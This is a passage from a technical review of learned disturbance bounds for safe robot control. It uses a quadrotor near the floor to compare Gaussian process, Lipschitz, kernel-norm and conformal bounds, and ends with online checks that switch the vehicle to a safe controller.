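For a straight vertical stop, however, the main part of ground effect is harmless. Extra lift helps a descending vehicle brake, so a bound that is too narrow on the upward side does not make the stop unsafe. The learned bound becomes dangerous if its lower limit includes lift that may be absent. Yang and colleagues note that fast forward flight reduces the lift, because some of the air under the vehicle escapes. The two-variable model includes only altitude and vertical speed, so it treats forward flight and vertical descent as the same state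 when those values match. If the bound included at least 0.5 m/s² of lift all the way down, a quadrotor descending at 3 m/s would start to brake at 0.69 m. In still air without that lift, it would hit the floor at about 0.8 m/s.

Whether a state counts as visited also depends on which variables are recorded. Shi and colleagues flew a drone along an ellipse that lay partly over a table, with a sharp change in lift at the table's edge. They had to collect a new data set and add horizontal position to the network's inputs. If only altitude and speed were recorded, a height reached over open floor would also count as visited over the table, where the disturbance is different.

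At the ceiling, by contrast, extra lift pulls the vehicle towards the surface. *Ceiling Effects for Hybrid Aerial-Surface Locomotion of Small Rotorcraft* (2019) reports that the maximum thrust of a 50 mm propeller rose from 3.7 to 5.6 N when the ceiling was 2 mm away. For a 23 mm propeller at 1 mm, it rose to 2.5 times its normal value. At these distances the vehicle is almost touching the ceiling, so the figures are little help in estimating the disturbance 10 cm below it. They do confirm that the strongest disturbances can be confined to a layer that a cautious vehicle would never enter.

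### Thrust commands that the robot has not tried

A vehicle can visit every altitude and speed in the room and still have no measurements at full thrust, the command the safe controller relies on. The framework fills this gap by assuming that the disturbance does not depend on the control.

Measurements near the ground contradict that assumption. Yang and colleagues model the extra lift as thrust multiplied by a function of height, and this model matched their data from the test stand and real flights. In the running example, hover thrust produces 9.8 m/s² and full thrust 15.8 m/s². A 30% gain therefore adds 2.9 m/s² at hover and 4.7 m/s² during emergency braking. Shi and colleagues also gave their network the rotor speeds as an input, because the disturbance force changed with them.

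The error is again on the safe side here, since the vehicle brakes harder than the samples from hovering suggest. The assumption is also too cautious at the ceiling, because the safe controller cuts the thrust there, which removes the suction, but a bound learned at hover thrust would still include it.

An error in the maximum thrust is more dangerous. Suppose the thrust model is exact at hover, but a weak battery limits full thrust to 90% of its nominal value. Measurements at hover thrust cannot reveal this limit, so after the vehicle has hovered and moved slowly through the whole room, all its residuals are zero and the learned bound has shrunk to almost nothing. The vehicle then descends at 3 m/s, reaches the edge of the safe set at a height of 0.75 m, and applies full thrust. It brakes at 4.4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s² and hits the floor at about 1.5 m/s.

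Including the control in the kernel would remedy this by widening the interval for thrust commands the vehicle has not tried, but the result can be very restrictive. If thrust is measured by the net acceleration it produces, from 0 at hover to 6 m/s² at full thrust, and the disturbance changes over a length scale of 3 m/s², then full thrust is two length scales from hover. The interval there has 99% of its full width even at a state where the vehicle has hovered a thousand times. With a signal scale of 3.5 m/s², its half-width is 6.8 m/s², which exceeds the 6 m/s² of braking that full thrust provides. The half-width also exceeds the braking at every lower thrust above hover, so the computation would find no safe descending state anywhere in the room.

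With a signal scale of 0.3 m/s², the same data would permit almost everything, and the weak battery would still cause a crash. Each override supplies samples at full thrust, but by then the vehicle already depends on the result. Physical knowledge can sometimes replace these samples. If extra lift is proportional to thrust, as Yang and colleagues found, a measurement at hover also gives the extra lift at full thrust. The same method does not work for a battery that fails only under heavy load, because its effect is not proportional to thrust.

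## Assumptions that could justify a bound in unvisited states

In unvisited states, the width of a Gaussian process bound depends almost entirely on the assumed signal scale. Any other method also has to make an assumption about those states, and a good assumption is one that an engineer can defend without having flown there.

We can compare the candidates on one flight. The quadrotor has measured zero disturbance at heights of 1.0 m and above, and has no measurements below 1.0 m. If it descends at 3 m/s, it must brake at 1.5 m under a Gaussian process with a signal scale of 3.5 m/s², but can wait until 0.81 m if the signal scale is 0.3 m/s².

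### A fixed physical envelope

The simplest assumption is that the disturbance never exceeds some value d_max in any state. The bound is then the part of the learned interval that lies within the envelope:

[ max(d̄(x) − zσ(x), −d_max), min(d̄(x) + zσ(x), d_max) ].

Suppose the engineer is sure the disturbance stays within ±3 m/s² and uses the larger signal scale. The learned interval widens below 1.0 m until it reaches ±3 m/s² at 0.77 m, and the envelope keeps it there down to the floor. The apparent floor at 0.40 m disappears, and the vehicle can start braking at 1.19 m instead of 1.5 m. A constant bound of 3 m/s² without measurements would also require 1.5 m, so the improvement depends on both the data and the envelope. An envelope wider than the control authority of 6 m/s² would leave the lowest layer closed.

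Although flight data can refute an envelope, they cannot confirm it where the vehicle has not flown. Evidence for those places has to come from physics or from separate tests, such as Yang and colleagues' force measurements near the ground. These envelopes usually fail because someone left out a cause of disturbance. For example, an engineer might calculate how hard the strongest draught in the room can push on the vehicle's body but overlook the thrust that rotors lose in descending air. The two-variable model increases this risk because its disturbance also includes the effects of the ten omitted variables.

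Akella, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Disturbances Online for Risk-Aware Control*, doubt that designers know the disturbances accurately in advance. They had a drone learn a bound on its model error from less than a minute of flight in wind and ground effect. Their method needs no envelope, but its guarantee depends on a limit on a function's norm, which is harder to judge than an envelope.

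### A limit on the rate of change

Fisac and colleagues' assumption that the disturbance changes at a limited rate becomes a bound once the engineer puts a number on that rate, called the *Lipschitz constant* L. If a measurement d̂ at state x′ has an error of at most e, then at every other state x

d̂ − e − L·|x − x′| ≤ d(x) ≤ d̂ + e + L·|x − x′|.

With several measurements, the bound is the overlap of their intervals. If L and e are correct, this bound holds at all states with certainty, so there is no gap between pointwise and joint coverage.

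From a noise-free zero at 1.0 m, the half-width grows by L for every metre of descent:

| L (m/s² per metre) | Half-width at the floor (m/s²) | Closed to hovering and descent | Height to start braking at 3 m/s (m) | Share of a 2.8 m room allowed at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | nothing | 0.92 | 67% |
| 4 | 4 | nothing | 1.08 | 61% |
| 8 | 8 | below 0.25 m | 1.38 | 51% |
| 16 | 16 | below 0.63 m | 1.56 | 44% |

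With L = 4, full thrust can resist the worst disturbance all the way down. With L = 8, the half-width of the disturbance interval reaches 6 m/s² at a height of 0.25 m, and the computation excludes all lower heights from the safe set. This interval keeps growing with distance from the data, whereas a Gaussian process interval levels off, so it combines well with an envelope.

The table assumes that the vehicle has already flown at 3 m/s above 1.0 m. If it has never exceeded 1 m/s, the bound needs a second constant for speed, for example 2 m/s² for each additional m/s. At 0.5 m and 3 m/s, with L = 4 for altitude, the two allowances add up to 2 + 4 = 6 m/s², which is the entire control authority. The bound is therefore widest for fast flight at low altitude, which is also where the edge of the safe set lies.

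The case for using L comes mostly from research on tuning controllers. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, examine SafeOpt, a family of algorithms that tune a controller on a real machine by testing only settings predicted to be safe. The unknown function in their problem maps settings to performance instead of states to disturbances, but the extrapolation problem is the same. Their alternative, LoSBO, decides what is safe from L and the noise limit alone and uses a Gaussian process only to choose which safe setting to try next. A bad kernel can then make the search inefficient but not unsafe. They argue that engineers can derive L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations.

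Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, also prefer L and replace the Gaussian process. Their algorithm, CoLSafe, estimates the function at a point by averaging the measurements within a fixed distance λ. If there are any, the error bound is Lλ plus a noise term; otherwise it is infinite. The average therefore gives no finite bound at an unvisited point with no measurements within λ. The algorithm extends its safe set to such points by allowing for a change of L times the distance, as in the formula above.

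CoLSafe's advantage is its speed. An earlier version, *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (2024), took 12.5 seconds to choose the next setting for a simulated robot arm after about 400 trials, while SafeOpt took more than an hour. That version explored a smaller region than SafeOpt, but in the 2025 simulations CoLSafe had the larger safe set from the first trial, so the result seems to depend on the settings.

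Baumann and colleagues also mention estimating L from data. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the full paper behind the work of Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, rejects this where every failure has serious consequences, because the measurements needed for the estimate would already have to be safe. This objection seems decisive for the quadrotor. By the standard ground-effect formula with a rotor radius of 12 cm, the lift at hover thrust changes by only about 0.05 m/s² per metre between 1.0 and 0.5 m, but by about 44 m/s² per metre between 12 and 6 cm. An estimate from the upper part of the room would therefore be hundreds of times too small. The correct constant is hardly more useful, because L = 44 excludes everything below 0.86 m.

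The engineer needs to limit only how fast a downward push can grow towards the floor, because extra lift does no harm in a straight vertical stop. A separate, smaller constant L for that direction may be defensible in a room with still air. It would fail at the edge of a jet from an air vent, where a downward push could build up to 3 m/s² over 5 cm, which requires L = 60.

### A limit on the norm in the kernel's function space

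The standard guarantees for Gaussian processes at all states make a different assumption, which takes a little explaining. Place copies of the kernel at chosen states x₁, x₂ and so on, multiply each by a weight α and add them:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with ‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

All such sums and their limits form the kernel's function space (*reproducing kernel Hilbert space*). The *norm* ‖f‖ is large if the function is large compared with the signal scale or varies quickly compared with the length scale. For example, a bell-shaped push with peak H and the same width as the kernel has norm H/σ_f, so a push of 3 m/s² has norm 0.86 if the signal scale σ_f is 3.5 m/s², and 10 if it is 0.3 m/s².

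Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, assume that the unknown function belongs to this space and that its norm is at most B. The noise may have any distribution whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|d(x) − d̄(x)| ≤ β_N σ(x) for every state x and every number N of measurements,

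where β_N = B + R √( log det(K + λ̄I) − 2 log δ ) and λ̄ is 1 or the noise variance used in the regression, whichever is larger. The disturbance is a fixed function here, and the probability refers only to the noise. So β_N takes the place of the factor 1.96 and gives joint coverage without any counting of patches. In their simulations with 50 measurements and correct kernel settings, β was between 4 and 5, and the function stayed within the bound everywhere in every repetition.

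Far from the data, though, the theorem gives no tighter bound than its own assumption does. As σ(x) approaches σ_f, the half-width approaches a value of at least Bσ_f. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the norm limit already implies |d(x)| ≤ Bσ_f at every state, before any measurement. With the squared exponential kernel, it also implies that d changes by at most Bσ_f/ℓ per unit of distance. Choosing B therefore sets both a limit on the disturbance's magnitude and a Lipschitz constant, although no instrument measures in the units of B.

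In the altitude example, B = 0.86 with a signal scale of 3.5 m/s² and a length scale of 0.5 m gives an envelope of 3 m/s² and L = 6. A vehicle descending at 3 m/s then has to brake at a height of 1.09 m. If the designer doubles B to be careful, the braking height rises to 1.44 m.

In a control example, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe simulated a mass on a spring with an unknown friction force, which they knew beforehand to lie within ±7. The learned bound was much tighter and gave the controller considerably more room. Part of that tightening came from the assumption, because they used a kernel with a signal scale of 2 and set the norm to 2, which together limit the force to ±4 before any data. Their 100 measurements were also spread over the whole range of states, so the example shows a gain between measurements but not beyond them.

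Between measurements, a better calculation can make the bound less sensitive to B, the assumed norm limit. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) compares a Gaussian process bound with one computed by optimisation from the same noisy samples on a grid. When B doubled from 1,200 to 2,400, the average width of the Gaussian process bound rose from 1,090 to 2,158, while that of the optimised bound rose only from 20.3 to 24.4. Far from all samples, no calculation can remove the dependence on B, because a function can match every measurement and then grow large while staying within the norm limit.

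### Why the norm limit is rarely known

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reviews the known formulas for the norm and finds none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Formulas that use the function's values at sample points generally give only lower bounds. Others describe the norm as a kind of energy that penalises rapid variation, which helps intuition but does not produce a number. Choosing a very large bound B does not solve this, because the search may get stuck and nobody can tell what counts as very large.

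Even a reliable envelope does not give a value for the norm bound B. For the squared exponential kernel, a bell-shaped disturbance has an infinite norm, however weak it is, if its width (one standard deviation) is less than about 0.71 length scales. With a length scale of 0.5 m, this means any width below 35 cm. A disturbance confined to a thin layer near the floor may therefore have no correct B.

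The paper also measures what happens if B is wrong. In each test, SafeOpt searched the same simulated function 10,000 times, and the researchers counted the runs in which it tried at least one unsafe setting:

| How SafeOpt set the width of its bound | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Always two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| From the theorem, with the correct norm of 10 | 0 |
| From the theorem, with an assumed norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |

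The theorem guaranteed at most 1% unsafe runs, so the wrong norm produced at least 13 times as many as the theorem allowed. Most published implementations nevertheless use a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, as Fisac and colleagues do. In another test, the researchers drew 100 measurements from a quarter of the range and checked a bound of two standard deviations over the whole range. The bound failed somewhere in 27% of the data sets on average, and this rate varied widely between functions. This test resembles the quadrotor's situation because most of the range had no data.

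Akella and colleagues rely on the same kind of limit B. They also assume that neighbouring states have similar disturbance levels, and they check this on the data they collected, which cannot confirm it elsewhere. The probability guaranteed by their theorem also falls with each added group of measurements. With groups of 50 and a risk level of 10%, it is 99.5% after one group and 73% after 60 groups, which take one minute to collect at 50 measurements per second.

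### Unknown kernel settings

Both B and the learned interval refer to a particular kernel, whose settings usually come from a fit. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe show that assuming too short a length scale is harmless, because the shorter kernel's space contains every function in the longer kernel's space. The norm limit may, however, have to rise by a factor of up to the square root of the ratio of the length scales, which is missing from the published statement. Assuming too long a length scale can break the guarantee. When they assumed 0.5 for functions generated with 0.2, the 99% bound failed too often for 6 of 50 functions.

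They also derived a bound that tolerates a wrong kernel. It contained the function every time, but its average width was about 95. With the usual signal scale of 1, a function with a norm of 2 always stays between −2 and 2, a range of width 4, so this bound is far looser than the range already implied by its own assumption.

In *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021) start from a probability distribution over the hyperparameters, update it with the data, and find a range that contains the true values with a chosen probability. They compute the standard deviation using the shortest length scales in that range, then multiply it by a factor large enough to cover all the others. The same approach works for the signal scale, using the largest value in the range.

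The quadrotor's short, calm flight was consistent with a signal scale of up to 0.86 m/s². If the data also allow a length scale as short as 0.25 m, the half-width at the floor rises from about 0.6 to 1.7 m/s², and the vehicle brakes at 0.99 m instead of 0.81 m. If the air in the lowest half metre pushes down at 3 m/s², the vehicle then hits the floor at about 0.4 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s.

Capone and colleagues tested the method on several standard data sets. On measurements from a Sarcos robot arm with 850 training points, 98% of the test points lay outside the ordinary interval, 76% outside the interval of a method that averages over many settings, and 8% outside theirs. The multiplying factor from their theorem was too large to be practical, so they used the same small constant for all methods. The results therefore support using short length scales but do not test the guarantee. They also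 chose the test points at random from the same data sets rather than from a new region.

The method still assumes a stationary kernel, so it does not account for air behaving differently near the floor. Liu and Kok (2025), in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, bound the extreme values expected over unseen data instead of scaling the posterior variance. Their tightest results apply only to particular kernels, so they too depend on the choice of kernel.

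### Regression for a shift in the states

Machine learning researchers describe the problem as a difference between the source distribution, from which the training states come, and the target distribution, from which the states the robot will visit next come. Under *covariate shift*, these distributions differ but the relation between state and disturbance stays the same. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2019) build a regression method on this assumption in *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control*.

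The method chooses predictions that do best against an adversary. The adversary may pick any relation between state and disturbance that agrees with certain averages of the training data, and the errors count at the target states. In the simplest case, the solution is a Gaussian with variance

σ²(x) = 1 / ( 1/σ₀² + 2θ r(x) ), where r(x) = P_src(x)/P_trg(x).

P_src and P_trg are the densities of the source and target distributions, θ is a learned positive number, and σ₀ is the standard deviation of a *base distribution* that the designer chooses. Suppose that σ₀ = 1 m/s² and 2θ = 100. At states that are equally common in both distributions, the standard deviation is 0.10 m/s². At a state that is 100 times rarer in the data than in the planned flight, the standard deviation is 0.71 m/s². At a state with no data, r(x) is zero and the standard deviation is σ₀. The base distribution plays the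 same role as the prior of a Gaussian process, and the designer has equally little evidence for choosing it.

Liu and colleagues prove two error bounds. One limits the average squared error on the target states and is proportional to W, the largest ratio of target to source density. If the training flights covered heights from 1.0 to 2.8 m and the next flight covers the whole room evenly, W is infinite. If 1% of the training measurements came evenly from the lowest metre, W would be about 36 and the bound would be finite. But it would limit only the average squared error over the flight, and a large error in just one place can cause a crash.

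The other bound covers every state within a given distance of the data, but it again depends on the Lipschitz constant L. The error may grow by up to L + L̂ per unit of distance, where L̂ is the learned model's Lipschitz constant. If both are 4 m/s² per metre, the allowance at the floor is 8 m/s², twice what L alone gives, because the model's prediction and the real disturbance may change in opposite directions.

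Their algorithm uses a multiple of the largest predicted standard deviation along a planned trajectory instead of either bound. This is valid if the real function comes from the predicted distribution. In a simulated drone landing, the algorithm began with slow descents, retrained after each one and then chose the fastest landing that still looked safe. It landed in less time than the Gaussian process versions they tried, without landing too hard. The test was fairly realistic because the simulator used ground effect learned from real flights. With σ₀ = 1 and a multiple of 1, however, the bound could never be more than one unit, so a larger disturbance near the ground would have exceeded it. The algorithm's best protection is to order its flights in small steps, which keeps W from becoming large.

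*Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems* (2020), which uses the same regression, explicitly assumes that the dynamics for a given state and control are the same in training and target. The assumption fails if the state omits something that affects the dynamics, such as the table under Shi and colleagues' drone. An engineer can check for such differences where both the training and target distributions have data, but not where only the target distribution does.

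### Calibration on held-out data

*Conformal prediction* does not require a correct kernel or Gaussian noise. The engineer sets aside some measurements, fits the model to the rest and computes a score for each measurement set aside, for example

sᵢ = |d̂ᵢ − d̄(xᵢ)| / σ(xᵢ).

With 99 held-out measurements, let q be the 95th smallest score. The calibrated interval d̄(x) ± qσ(x) contains the next measurement with probability at least 95%. The proof needs only *exchangeability*, meaning that all orderings of the 99 old scores and the new one are equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than q. A poor model makes q large, but the guarantee still holds.

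The guarantee holds on average over all states the robot visits. Suppose the quadrotor spends 2% of its time in the lowest half metre, both during calibration and afterwards. An interval that is right 97% of the time higher up and never right near the floor still has 95% coverage overall.

If the vehicle has never been near the floor, exchangeability fails altogether, because scores from calm air do not have the same distribution as those from the layer below. Calibration corrects the interval for errors in visited states and applies the same correction everywhere. With the signal scale of 0.3 m/s², if calibration above 1.0 m gives q = 2.5, the half-width at the floor is about 0.74 m/s², and a vehicle descending at 3 m/s brakes at 0.83 m. If the air in the lowest half metre adds a downward acceleration of 3 m/s², the vehicle hits the floor at 1.4 m/s.

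A learning robot also breaks exchangeability when it acts on a tighter bound. The bound enlarges the safe set, the robot flies into the added region, and the next scores come from states that the calibration data did not include. Engineers can simulate this shift by calibrating on data from above 1.5 m and testing between 1.0 and 1.5 m. A failure in that test would be a clear warning, but a success would be only weak evidence that the bound holds in the last 20 cm above the floor, where the air changes most.

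### A calibrated disturbance inside a world model

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) applies conformal calibration to robots that have no hand-written equations of motion. These robots use a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state. For each action, the network predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state. The safety computation is the same game as before, except that the adversary replaces the predicted distribution with a worse one.

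Two constraints keep the adversary plausible. The new distribution must stay within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, of the prediction. It must also rarely lead to latent states that look unlike the training data. Seo and Bajcsy set both thresholds using held-out trajectories. Because successive steps of a trajectory depend on each other and are not exchangeable, they calibrate on the largest score in each trajectory. With the chosen probability, all steps of a new trajectory from the same source then lie within the threshold.

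They tested the thresholds on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. One disturbance randomly reversed the steering, and another pushed the car's position. Because they knew the real dynamics, they could compare the result with the exact safe set:

| Limits on the adversary | Unsafe states classified as safe (reversed steering / position) | Safe states classified as unsafe (reversed steering / position) |
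|---|---|---|
| Half the calibrated distance | 13.6% / 27.1% | 1.1% / 0.1% |
| Calibrated distance | 4.6% / 6.6% | 3.7% / 2.3% |
| Twice the calibrated distance | 2.2% / 0.7% | 12.6% / 73.3% |
| Calibrated distance, unfamiliar states allowed | 0.1% / 0.0% | 38.1% / 75.9% |

So calibration found a useful size for the set that would have been hard to guess. On a real robot arm that slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, the supervisor reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. The engineers changed the friction between trials by putting different tapes on the spatula, and the robot could not observe which tape was on it. This is good evidence that the method handles hidden variation in a familiar task.

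The calibration covers trajectories like the held-out ones. The egg task had 50 of these, so even the largest of their scores covers a new trajectory with a probability of only 50/51, or 98%. Human operators produced the held-out trajectories, but the supervisor changes the robot's actions and thus the states it reaches. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that the coverage holds on average, not for each state, and that it may weaken as the adversary steers the predictions away from the calibration data. They also note that the adversary cannot produce outcomes that the world model has not learned to represent.

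The constraint on unfamiliar states is the most important difference from a Gaussian process bound. The method needs it because, as the table shows, the supervisor otherwise treats a large share of safe states as unsafe. But the constraint works by keeping unfamiliar outcomes out of the worst case. If a quadrotor's world model had no data from near the floor, the constraint would discourage the adversary from pushing the vehicle there, whereas a Gaussian process with a large signal scale would treat that region as fatal.

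## Checking the bound while the system runs

A robot gets its first direct evidence about an unvisited state when it arrives there. If the assumptions behind the bound were wrong, the residuals measured as the robot approaches may show it, and the supervisor can then switch to the safe controller before the robot goes any further. Computing a new safe set takes seconds or minutes, but comparing a residual with the existing bound takes almost no time. Akametalu and colleagues built such a check in 2014, and Fisac and colleagues later replaced it with a probabilistic one.

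### The reliability margin

The 2014 check measures how close the latest residual d̂ is to the edge of the bound. For a bound with centre c and half-width w, the *reliability margin* is

1 − |d̂ − c| / w.

The margin is 1 at the centre of the interval, 0 at its edge and negative outside. With a bound of ±1.5 m/s², a residual of −0.3 m/s² gives a margin of 0.8, one of −1.35 gives 0.1, and one of −1.8 gives −0.2.

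The supervisor also keeps a level L, which starts at zero. The learner may act only while the vehicle's safety value V(x) is above L. Whenever the margin falls to or below a chosen threshold, the supervisor raises L to the current V(x), unless L is already higher. Raising L shrinks the allowed region to the inside of the vehicle's current level set, and the safe controller takes over at once.

Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the descending quadrotor measures a disturbance of −1.35 m/s² when its safety value is 0.6 m. From then on, the learner can hover only between 0.6 and 2.2 m. The upper limit falls because the level set at 0.6 also runs below the ceiling, so a strong disturbance near the floor also rules out the top 60 cm of the room.

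Akametalu proves that the vehicle stays safe if the margin is still positive when it triggers the check and the bound is correct along at least one level set between zero and the vehicle's safety value at that moment. The check only makes the safe controller take over earlier, while there are still level sets between the vehicle's safety value and zero. It does not test whether the bound is correct along any of them.

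A sudden change in the disturbance can violate the first condition. In the room where the air pushes down at 0.5 m/s² above half a metre and at 3 m/s² below it, a bound of ±1.5 m/s² is correct along the level set at 0.5. But the margin stays at 0.67 until the vehicle reaches the lower layer, then drops to −1. By then, a vehicle descending at 3 m/s has already crossed the level set that would have protected it.

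### A bound ten times too small

The flights with a bound a tenth of its previous size tested this rule with a threshold of 0.1. Without the check, the quadrotor had hit the ground twice with that bound. The constraint set ran from 0.2 to 2.8 m, where the lower limit is the height of the vehicle's centre when its base touches the ground.

With the check, the margin was negative from the start. The supervisor raised L to the current safety value, and the safe controller moved the vehicle to a state with a higher safety value. The residuals there were also outside the bound, so L rose again. This continued until the vehicle reached the grid cell with the highest safety value in the room. By the formula for V, that cell is close to a hover at 1.5 m, halfway between the two limits.

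The proof did not cover this flight because the margin was never positive, and Akametalu describes the retreat as the system's best effort. The vehicle also stopped following its path altogether. Akametalu accepts this when a model is wrong everywhere, because the alternative was a crash.

The rule reacts just as strongly to much weaker evidence. It uses one reading at a time and never lowers L after raising it. If a learned bound has shrunk to ±0.2 m/s² and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², a reading of −0.5 m/s² is unremarkable, but it gives a margin of about −1.5 and the learner loses access to part of the room.

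### Local confidence

Fisac and colleagues use all the readings instead of the latest one. After the bound has been computed, the supervisor keeps adding new residuals to the Gaussian process without changing its settings. This gives an up-to-date mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x) for the disturbance, while the bound itself stays where it was, from d₋(x) to d₊(x). The *local confidence* is the probability that the disturbance at the present state is within the bound:

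λ(x) = Φ( (d₊(x) − m(x)) / s(x) ) − Φ( (d₋(x) − m(x)) / s(x) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. If the disturbance has several components, λ is the product of their probabilities. The switching rule becomes

action = the learner's, if V(x) > 0 and λ(x) > λ₀
action = the safe controller's, otherwise.

The designer chooses a threshold λ₀ below p, the probability used to build the intervals. A threshold close to p causes overrides after minor deviations. With a low threshold, the disturbance is more likely to leave the bound before the supervisor steps in.

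Suppose the old data gave a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², so that the 95% bound is ±0.98 m/s². New readings move the mean to −0.6 and reduce the standard deviation to 0.3, which lowers the local confidence from 95% to 90%. In their flights, Fisac and colleagues kept the old standard deviation to simplify the programming, which would give 78% here. They describe this as conservative, and it is as long as the new mean lies within the bound. If the mean is outside the bound, the larger standard deviation makes the confidence too high, but the confidence is below 50% with either standard deviation, so it still falls below any threshold of 50% or more.

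The noisy reading of −0.5 m/s² now lowers the confidence in the ±0.2 m/s² bound only from 95% to 93%, because the Gaussian process attributes most of the reading to noise. If the vehicle retreats to a state where the confidence is above λ₀, the learner resumes control.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for the global confidence, because the global guarantee covers whole level sets. If the disturbance comes from the assumed Gaussian process, the safe controller keeps V from falling at the current state with probability at least λ(x). This applies only to the current moment. It extends to all future time if the bound is correct along a suitable level set, but the supervisor does not check that condition.

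### A fan switched on in flight

Fisac and colleagues tested local confidence against a disturbance that the vehicle had never experienced. They used a Hummingbird quadrotor, which is lighter and more sensitive to wind than the Pelican they used in other flights. The disturbance bound was ±2 m/s² everywhere, more than wide enough to cover the vehicle's ordinary model error, and the system did not recompute it. The learner followed a slow up-and-down path and improved a hand-tuned controller.

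At about 45 seconds, they switched on a fan on the ground that blew sideways at the vehicle. The fan pointed slightly upward, so its effect grew as the vehicle came lower. The controllers for tilt and sideways position had to work harder in the airflow, and this also disturbed the vertical motion.

Although the ordinary switching rule was active, the quadrotor without the check flew into the airflow and struck the ground repeatedly, and did so again when the path next led downwards. With the check, the supervisor detected the mismatch near the floor and overrode the learner, and the quadrotor stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the two-minute flight.

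This test is better evidence for an online check than the earlier one, because the bound was wrong in only one part of the room and the vehicle had to detect the error on its way there. However, the test compared only one flight with the check to one without. The conditions also favoured detection, since the vehicle flew slowly and the disturbance grew towards the ground.

### Local confidence at unvisited states

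Just after a refit, the new readings and the old ones are the same set. The mean m(x) is then the centre of the interval and s(x) is the standard deviation that set its width, so

λ(x) = Φ(z) − Φ(−z) = p

at every state. With p = 95%, the confidence is 95% at a height where the vehicle has hovered for an hour and 95% at a height it has never reached.

For the quadrotor that has flown only above 1.0 m, the Gaussian process gives an interval with 95% confidence at the floor whether its signal scale is 3.5 or 0.3 m/s², although the first interval is more than ten times as wide as the second. The 95% is calculated by assuming that the signal scale is correct, so it cannot be used to detect a wrong one.

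More flying in the upper part of the room barely changes this, because with a length scale of 0.5 m, the assumed correlation between the disturbances at heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m is only 2%. In any case, the supervisor evaluates the confidence only at the current state.

The check can therefore warn of trouble in an unvisited region only if the disturbance already starts to change on the way there.

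### The guaranteed warning time

Fisac and colleagues give a formula for how long a bound that is right now must remain right:

Δt = m / ( (L_d + L_D) C ).

Here m is the distance from the current disturbance to the nearest edge of the bound, in m/s². The 2014 margin is this distance divided by the half-width. L_d and L_D are the Lipschitz constants, with respect to the state, of the real disturbance and of the bound's edges, and C is the maximum speed of the state.

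The proof starts from the fact that the state moves by at most CΔt in a time Δt. Over that distance, the disturbance changes by at most L_d CΔt, and the edge of the bound moves towards the disturbance by at most L_D CΔt. If these two changes add up to less than m, the disturbance is still inside the bound.

If the disturbance is 1 m/s² from the edge of the bound, the constants add up to 4 and the speed limit is 5, the guaranteed warning time is 1/(4 × 5) = 0.05 s. A quadrotor descending at 3 m/s covers 15 cm in that time. Even in still air at full thrust, it needs 0.5 s to stop, ten times the guaranteed warning time. A guaranteed warning of 0.5 s would require the disturbance to be 10 m/s² from the edge of the bound, but a bound that wide exceeds the control authority of 6 m/s².

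A speed limit of 5 is also optimistic, because the state includes the vehicle's speed as well as its altitude. If both count equally, a quadrotor braking at 6 m/s² from 3 m/s already moves through the state space at 6.7. With slow sensors, the whole warning period can fall between two readings. The simulated drone of Tonkens and colleagues received a disturbance measurement every 0.25 s, five times as long as a warning of 0.05 s.

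The formula gives the worst-case warning time, and the actual warning is often longer. But computing the worst case requires L_d, and Oh and colleagues note that a valid Lipschitz bound on the dynamics is hard to certify from finite data. Without the constants, the theorem guarantees only that the warning time is greater than zero.

### Sudden and gradual changes

To see how this affects whether the vehicle crashes, suppose the air in a room is still above half a metre and pushes down at 3 m/s² below that height, while the bound is ±0.5 m/s² everywhere. The learner descends at a constant speed until the supervisor steps in. We assume a perfect check that triggers the moment the vehicle enters the lower layer.

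| Descent speed (m/s) | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | hits the floor at 0.7 m/s | stops at 0.33 m |
| 1.5 | hits the floor at 1.0 m/s | stops at 0.13 m |
| 2.0 | hits the floor at 1.3 m/s | hits the floor at 1.0 m/s |
| 3.0 | hits the floor at 1.5 m/s | hits the floor at 1.5 m/s |

The check prevents the crash at speeds of up to 1.7 m/s. At 3 m/s it makes no difference, because it can only hand control to the safe controller, which has been giving full thrust since V reached zero at 0.82 m. Once the system is at the edge of the safe set, a better check does not help if the bound is wrong just beyond it.

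If the push instead increases linearly from zero at 1.0 m to 3 m/s² at the floor, a reliability margin with a threshold of 0.1 triggers at 0.85 m. The vehicle can then stop from speeds up to about 2.7 m/s. The push at the floor is the same as before, and the extra metre per second comes entirely from the earlier warning.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested a related check on a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Their supervisor compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image, and takes the lowest safety value within a radius that grows with the recent prediction errors. The error was small outside the zone and rose sharply on entry, when the car still had room to steer around an obstacle.

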